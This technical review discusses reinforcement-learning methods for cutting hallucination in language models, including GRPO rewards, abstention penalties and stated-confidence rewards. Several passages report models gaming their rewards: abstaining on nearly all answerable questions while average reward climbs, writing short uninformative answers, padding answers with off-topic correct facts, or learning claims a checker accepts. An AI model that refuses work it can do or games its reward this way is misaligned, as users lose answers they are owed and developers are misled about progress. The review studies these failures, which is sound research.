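$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

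Training raises the probability of an answer's tokens if the answer's advantage is positive and lowers it if the advantage is negative. Suppose a model answers a question eight times and gets it right twice, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. A wrong answer therefore acts as a negative example even though its reward is zero. If all eight answers are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

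Training limits how far a single update can move a token's probability. It also applies a KL penalty, which subtracts β times a measure of how far the model has moved from a frozen copy of itself.

Sampling from the current model also reduces the risk of the squeezing effect, because a model rarely samples text to which it assigns very low probability.

### A reward for answers without errors

In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) used GRPO with a reward they call Binary RAR (retrieval-augmented reward). They took prompts that call for checkable facts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with OpenAI's models, and saved up to ten relevant web pages for each prompt. During training, a search program picks the eight passages most relevant to the model's answer, and another model, Qwen3-32B, checks the answer against them. The reward is 0 if Qwen3-32B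 finds any contradiction and 1 otherwise, so a long biography with one wrong date gets the same reward as one that is wrong throughout.

This check fails a claim only if a passage contradicts it, so an invented claim passes if none of the passages covers it. "I don't know" also earns the full reward. If a model has a probability q of being right, answering earns q on average and abstaining earns 1, so the reward alone would favour abstaining whenever the model has any doubt. The KL penalty counteracts this by keeping the model close to its earlier behaviour. In one test with the penalty's weight, β, at 0.001, the model learned to write short, uninformative answers, and raising β to 0.003 prevented this. The best setting varies, since the main experiments used 0.003 for Qwen3-4B and 0.001 for Qwen3-8B.

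The researchers compared this with SFT and DPO. They sampled eight answers to each prompt from the original model and scored them with VeriScore, which automatically splits an answer into claims and checks each one. SFT trained the model on the highest-scoring answer. DPO used the two answers of similar length whose scores differed most. The researchers also did two other RL runs, one with VeriScore as the reward and one with a judge of general quality.

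| Qwen3-8B | Wrong, of all claims in long answers | Wrong, of all short questions | AlpacaEval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 |
| SFT | 60.9% | 60.2% | 55.7 |
| DPO | 53.4% | 57.2% | 53.0 |
| RL, general quality | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0 |
| RL, VeriScore | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 |
| RL, Binary RAR | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 |

Reinforcement learning that rewarded general quality made long answers less accurate. In one example, correcting a factual error raised the quality judge's score by only 0.1 on a ten-point scale.

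With Binary RAR, the average number of claims in the model's biographies fell from 30.0 to 13.6, and nearly all of the reduction was in wrong claims. Wrong claims fell from about 21 to 5 per biography, while correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6.

On short questions, the model mostly learned to abstain. On PopQA, wrong answers fell from 71% to 27% of all questions and abstentions rose to 55%, while right answers fell from about 20% to 18%. When the prompt required a guess, the model got 20.6% right, compared with 20.2% before training. Its knowledge had changed little, but it had become better at choosing when to answer. On GPQA, the share of attempted answers that were right rose from 49% to 61%.

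The evidence that Binary RAR preserves other abilities is a little weaker than it looks in the table. Chen and colleagues stopped training if a model lost more than 10% on any of their ten general tests, then used the same tests to compare the methods. The model trained on VeriScore still lost 23% on AlpacaEval, so the rule may not have limited losses equally in every run.

### Separate rewards for right answers, abstentions and errors

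If only right answers earn a reward, training treats an abstention as an error. This is how Shi and colleagues' models lost their ability to abstain on unanswerable mathematics. A three-way reward gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. In a group of one abstention and one wrong answer, both advantages are zero if both responses score −1. With the three-way reward, the abstention has an advantage of +1 and the wrong answer has an advantage of −1.

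Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested this reward with GRPO in *TruthRL*. To build baselines for comparison, they sampled 256 answers to each training question and labelled the question unknown if none of the answers was right. They trained one baseline to imitate reference answers, replacing the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know". They trained another to imitate the model's own reasoning, using samples that ended in the right answer or, for unknown questions, in an abstention. The table gives averages over four sets of factual questions, which the models answered from memory.

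| Right / wrong / abstained, % | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 32.1 / 53.1 / 14.8 | 22.7 / 61.4 / 15.9 |
| Imitating references and "I don't know" | 19.9 / 33.5 / 46.6 | 9.8 / 11.3 / 78.9 |
| Imitating its own good samples | 31.7 / 56.8 / 11.5 | 23.8 / 48.4 / 27.8 |
| RL, abstaining scores as an error | 36.7 / 63.3 / 0.0 | 28.6 / 70.6 / 0.8 |
| RL, three-way reward | 31.0 / 20.5 / 48.5 | 18.6 / 12.9 / 68.5 |

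The three-way reward reduced Llama's wrong answers by about 33 per 100 questions and its right answers by one. It reduced Qwen's wrong answers by about 48 and its right answers by four. Both RL runs gave wrong answers a reward of −1, but errors fell only when abstaining scored higher than a wrong answer.

When the models could read retrieved documents, training increased right answers as well as abstentions. Llama's right answers rose from 37.7% to 44.4%, and its wrong answers fell from 54.1% to 18.8%.

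### When models stop answering

The same reward worked badly in *KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which used it to train Llama-3.1-8B on NaturalQuestions, a set of questions that people typed into Google. Abstention rose rapidly and accuracy fell. With the smallest batches, the model soon abstained on every question. When that happens, every answer in a group gets the same reward, so training can't correct the mistake.

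In the pilot study, the groups that could teach the model when to abstain mostly contained only wrong answers and abstentions. Suppose a group has six wrong answers scored −1 and two abstentions scored 0. The mean is −0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each abstention has an advantage of 0.75/0.433, or +1.73. If each wrong answer scored −0.01 instead, the mean would be −0.0075 and the standard deviation 0.00433, so each abstention's advantage would still be +1.73.

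He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, derive the general rule. In a group with only two different rewards, an answer with the higher one has the advantage

$$A_{\mathrm{high}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}}$$

where ρ is the share of answers with that reward. The size of the penalty has dropped out. A developer who raises it from 1 point to 9, to make the model answer only above 90% confidence, changes nothing in such a group.

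Even a small reward for abstaining can make a model refuse almost every question. In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained search agents, which look things up before answering, with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and 0.05 for an abstention. A model that maximized its expected reward would abstain only when its chance of being right was below 5%. Qwen2.5-7B instead refused 99.9% of questions, although it got 49% right after the same training with no reward for abstaining. When the team first fine-tuned the model on 5,000 examples of successful searching, it refused only 24% of questions, even with an abstention reward of 0.2. This is probably because more groups of sampled answers contained right ones, which make the model less likely to abstain.

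Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, varied the reward for abstaining on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams. The reward was 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. If the reward for abstaining is r, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when the chance of being right is above (1 + r)/2.

| Reward for abstaining | Break-even chance | Granite-3.3-2B: right / wrong / abstained, % | Qwen-3-4B: right / wrong / abstained, % |
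|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49 / 51 / 0 | 61 / 39 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46 / 46 / 7 | 60 / 33 / 7 |
| 0 | 50% | 15 / 6 / 78 | 56 / 27 / 16 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48 / 10 / 41 |

Before training, when the models had to answer every question, Granite got 47% right and Qwen got 68%. Granite's collapse begins once the break-even chance rises above its overall accuracy, while Qwen's accuracy is above the break-even chance in every row. The test had about 100 questions, so small differences mean little, but the rise in abstention from 7% to 78% is far too large to be random variation.

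### Why the KL penalty doesn't prevent it

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor*, explain this pattern mathematically. Let a be the model's probability of answering a question, v the corresponding log-odds and v₀ their value before training. If m is the average reward for answering, the combined push on v from the reward and the KL penalty is

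$$a(1-a)\,\bigl[\,m - \beta\,(v - v_0)\,\bigr]$$

The first factor is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.001 when it answers one time in a thousand. It multiplies both terms, so when the model rarely answers, the reward for answering and the pull back towards the original model both have little effect.

This wouldn't matter if the model could adjust its behaviour on each question separately, because it would keep answering the ones with a positive m. But the model uses the same weights for every question. If answering everything would lose points on average, training on the hard questions lowers the model's general tendency to answer, including on questions it can solve. By the time only the solvable questions are worth answering, the factor a(1 − a) is too small for the model to recover quickly.

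The average reward rises towards zero throughout training, because a model that doesn't answer receives no penalty. A developer who tracked only the average reward would think the model was steadily improving.

Che and colleagues tested the theory on Qwen2.5-1.5B with a mixture of easy and hard questions. On 500 questions that the model could usually solve, its median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to below 0.01 within ten updates in all three runs. When they forced it to answer, it was still right 94–97% of the time, so it had not forgotten the facts. In a control that removed only the reward signal from the hard questions, the median stayed at 1.000. A single run with a 7-billion-parameter model also collapsed within ten updates, then recovered after more than 6,000.

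These runs did not divide rewards by the standard deviation, so that step can't be the only cause of collapse. Dividing by it causes a separate problem once a model answers so rarely that a group contains at most one answer. The size of that answer's advantage then no longer depends on the penalty, so training encourages any answer with more than a 50% chance of being right. With a penalty of 4.5 points, the intended threshold would be 82%.

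The researchers designed their mixture so that answering everything would lose points, and the model's first token determined whether it refused. The experiment therefore shows that collapse can happen this way, but not how often it does.

The model's starting accuracy may also explain why *TruthRL* avoided the collapse. *TruthRL* took its training questions from a set called CRAG, according to *TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which reused them. With retrieved documents, Llama initially answered 48.8% of CRAG's test questions correctly and 43.5% incorrectly, so answering everything earned points on average. On NaturalQuestions, where *KARL* reports the collapse, the same model started with 38.7% right and 55.3% wrong.

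### Keeping the model answering

Gao, Huang and colleagues tried to prevent collapse by estimating during training what the model knows. If at least one answer in a group is right, right answers earn 1, and abstentions and errors earn −1. If none is right, abstentions earn 1 and errors earn −1. In the first of two training stages, half the questions use a simpler reward that only right answers earn, so groups with no right answers to those questions have no effect.

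| NaturalQuestions, right / wrong / abstained, % | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.7 / 55.3 / 6.0 | 23.0 / 44.5 / 32.5 |
| Reward for right answers only | 56.3 / 43.7 / 0.0 | 37.0 / 63.0 / 0.0 |
| Three-way reward | 34.9 / 11.5 / 53.6 | 11.9 / 5.1 / 83.0 |
| KARL | 42.7 / 16.7 / 40.6 | 26.3 / 24.2 / 49.5 |

KARL gave more right answers than the three-way reward but also more wrong ones. It is the better choice for Llama if a wrong answer does less than 1.5 times as much harm as a right answer does good, and for Qwen only if it does less than about 0.75 times as much.

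Much of KARL's gain in right answers seems to come from the simpler reward in the first stage. For groups of errors and abstentions, KARL's new reward gives the same advantages as the three-way reward after dividing by the standard deviation. When the team used the new reward alone from the start, Llama ended with 36.0% right, 14.0% wrong and 50.0% abstained, close to the three-way result. When they used only the simpler reward in the first stage, the model stopped abstaining and never relearned to, because it no longer produced any abstentions for the second stage to reward.

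KARL also uses a loose test of what a model knows. If any answer in a group is right, an abstention scores as badly as an error. A model with a 20% chance of getting a question right will produce at least one right answer in a group of eight 83% of the time, so KARL encourages guessing on questions the model usually gets wrong.

Zhang, Fan and colleagues instead set a different reward for abstaining on each question, based on how often an earlier version of the model got it right. They lower this reward when the model abstains more often than expected, and it can drop below the reward for a wrong answer. When it does, a group of errors and abstentions pushes the model back towards answering. After the initial fine-tuning, their best setting cut wrong answers from 43.6% to 27.9% of all questions, while right answers fell only from 55.2% to 52.9%.

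*TIAR* keeps the three-way reward but then adjusts the advantage of abstentions according to how many of the attempted answers in the group were right. It did better than the three-way reward alone on 17 of 31 test sets in AbstentionBench, which tests when models abstain. That is about what chance would produce, and Pan and colleagues trained each model only once.

### Rewards for stated confidence

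Che and colleagues propose removing the choice to abstain from training. The model answers every question and reports its confidence c, and whoever deploys it can discard answers below a chosen threshold. If Y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R = \alpha Y + 1 - (Y - c)^2$$

The squared term, known as the Brier score, is smallest on average when c equals the model's real chance of being right. Used alone, however, it can give a higher reward for an answer that is certain to be wrong than for one that might be right. Suppose the model has a 30% chance of being right and reports 30%. The squared error averages 0.21, for a reward of 0.79. If it instead gave an answer certain to be wrong and reported 0%, it would earn 1. With α = 2, the first answer earns an average of 2 × 0.3 + 0.79 = 1.39, which is more than the 1 that the wrong answer still earns.

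With this reward, Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy rose from 43% to 69% and its average squared error fell from 0.27 to 0.22, with no collapse. But the team used a probe to read the model's confidence from its hidden state, so the result doesn't show that the model could state its confidence accurately in words.

Damani and colleagues had already used a method called RLCR to train models to state a confidence with each answer. Its reward is correctness minus the squared error of the stated confidence, which amounts to α = 1. According to Che and colleagues, training with this reward can still stall at a point where the model is always wrong and reports 0% confidence.

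He and colleagues let the user put a confidence target in the prompt, as Kalai and colleagues proposed, and trained a single model to answer or abstain accordingly. In an earlier attempt, the model behaved the same way whatever the target was. The penalty for an error rose with the target, but most groups of sampled answers had only one or two different rewards, so dividing by the standard deviation removed the difference in penalties.

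The RLEC method drops that division. The penalty then reaches 9 at a target of 90% and would dominate training, so RLEC gradually scales down the rewards for high targets. By the end, a right answer at the 90% target earns 0.1 and a wrong one loses 0.9, which gives the same threshold. As the target rose from 10% to 90%, a 4-billion-parameter model's abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49%, and the accuracy of its answers rose from about 68% to 81%. The model had learned to respond to the target but was still overconfident at 90%.

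The results are much weaker for obscure facts. The table shows how far the accuracy of a 30-billion-parameter model's answers fell below the target, averaged over ten targets from 0% to 90%. Targets the model met count as zero. For RLCR, the team discarded answers whose stated confidence was below the target.

| Average shortfall, percentage points | Standard RL | RLCR | RLEC |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, mathematics | 1.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
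| HotpotQA, factual questions like those in training | 3.8 | 3.8 | 0.9 |
| AA-Omniscience | 26.5 | 27.0 | 20.9 |
| SimpleQA-Verified | 37.2 | 36.7 | 36.8 |

On SimpleQA-Verified, RLEC's score for right and wrong answers improved from −0.309 to −0.132, mainly because the model attempted fewer questions. The answers it still gave were about as overconfident as before. He and colleagues say errors on such questions more often come from missing knowledge, which makes confidence less useful for telling apart the questions the model can and can't answer. The model may also have little internal sign of which obscure facts it lacks, as Kazei found in Qwen3-1.7B.

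### Long answers that avoid the question

A model can hallucinate less in a long answer by writing about something other than what was asked. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues at Meta, 2025) reports this in a model rewarded for accuracy and detail. When asked who Leon Wildes is, the model said he is an immigration attorney, then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

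Their reward therefore has three parts. If an answer contains T claims, of which F have support on the web, the reward is

$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu\,W$$

where W is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to one from the original model and 0 otherwise. The first term rewards accuracy, the second detail and the third relevance. The team trained Llama-3.1-8B to reason before answering, first with SFT on its own most accurate answers and then with DPO or GRPO. The main version of GRPO sets λ to 0. The table gives averages over six sets of prompts.

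| Llama-3.1-8B | Supported, of all claims | Supported claims per answer | Preferred to the original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 45.0% | 23.5 | – |
| SFT | 55.9% | 17.5 | 51.0% |
| SFT, then DPO | 67.8% | 25.7 | 37.8% |
| SFT, then GRPO on accuracy only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| SFT, then GRPO on accuracy and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| SFT, then GRPO on accuracy and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |

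The last row has the highest accuracy and the most supported claims, but the judge rated its answers lowest because many of the facts had little to do with the question. Rewarding relevance fixed this but slightly lowered accuracy. In that version, unsupported claims fell from 22.1 to 10.8 per answer while supported claims increased, so the model did not become more accurate by giving less information.

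The researchers did not have people check these results, and they used versions of VeriScore for both the reward and the final measurements. The model could therefore have learned to write claims that VeriScore tends to accept.

Two existing reasoning models had support for a smaller share of their claims than related models that don't reason first. The share was 44.7% for DeepSeek-R1 and 55.0% for DeepSeek-V3, and 38.3% for QwQ-32B and 51.4% for Qwen 2.5 32B. Llama improved even though it also learned to reason before answering, which suggests that the choice of training reward matters more than reasoning itself.

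### Penalties or fresh answers

Unlike SFT, RL makes wrong answers less probable and trains on fresh answers from the current model. Either difference could explain why RL reduces hallucination more. The two comparisons of SFT, DPO and RL help to separate these explanations, because each includes an RL run that used the same kind of factuality score as its SFT and DPO runs.

| Wrong or unsupported, of all claims | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
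|---|---|---|
| Before training | 61.9% | 55.0% |
| SFT on the best answers | 60.9% | 44.1% |
| DPO, best against worse answers | 53.4% | 32.2% |
| RL on fresh answers | 40.6% | 30.3% |

DPO did better than SFT in both models, by 7.5 and 11.9 points. This supports the idea that training on rejected answers helps, though the Llama figure also reflects extra training, since DPO came after SFT. One reason may be that the best of eight answers can still contain many false claims. SFT makes all of those claims more probable, while DPO's effects on claims that appear in both the preferred and rejected answers tend to cancel out.

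The gain from fresh answers is less certain. RL lowered the rate by a further 12.8 points in Qwen but only 1.9 in Llama. The studies differ in their prompts, starting models and amount of training, so it isn't clear which difference matters.

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, tested the two halves of the training signal separately on mathematics problems. For each of 7,500 problems, the model wrote eight solutions. One version trained only on the correct solutions, making them more probable, and another only on the wrong ones, making them less probable. Both versions kept RL's use of fresh samples.

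Training only on wrong solutions worked about as well as training on both right and wrong ones. Qwen3-4B solved 94.0% of the test problems in one attempt after negative-only training and 93.9% after GRPO, which uses both. Positive-only training didn't improve it. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, positive-only training raised accuracy on the first attempt but made the model's solutions too alike. When it had more than eight attempts at each problem, it solved fewer problems than the original model.

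*Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) disputes how general this is. In its experiments, training on only correct or only incorrect solutions damaged reasoning, and the damage grew as training went on. Negative-only training of a Qwen mathematics model matched but did not beat a standard RL method when the model had 32 attempts. The paper concludes that both kinds of solution are necessary.

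The result may not carry over to facts, even if it holds widely in mathematics. Zhu and colleagues show that penalising a wrong token shifts probability towards alternatives that were already likely, as the unlikelihood term does. In a mathematics problem, one of those alternatives is often a correct step. But if a model has never seen someone's birthday, lowering the probability of 3 July mostly raises the probability of other wrong dates.

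Penalising wrong answers could also raise the probability of "I don't know", but only if the model already says it often enough. In Jha and colleagues' experiment with open-ended mathematics problems, Granite abstained only 0.03% of the time before training. RL with a penalty for errors cut its wrong answers from 54% to 34%, entirely by increasing the right ones, and it never learned to abstain. It did learn to abstain when the researchers first fine-tuned it on examples that included "I don't know". In one version, they replaced a random 30% of the answers with that reply. After RL, that version abstained on 39% of the problems and got 26% wrong, but it solved only 35%, compared with 66% for the version that never abstained.
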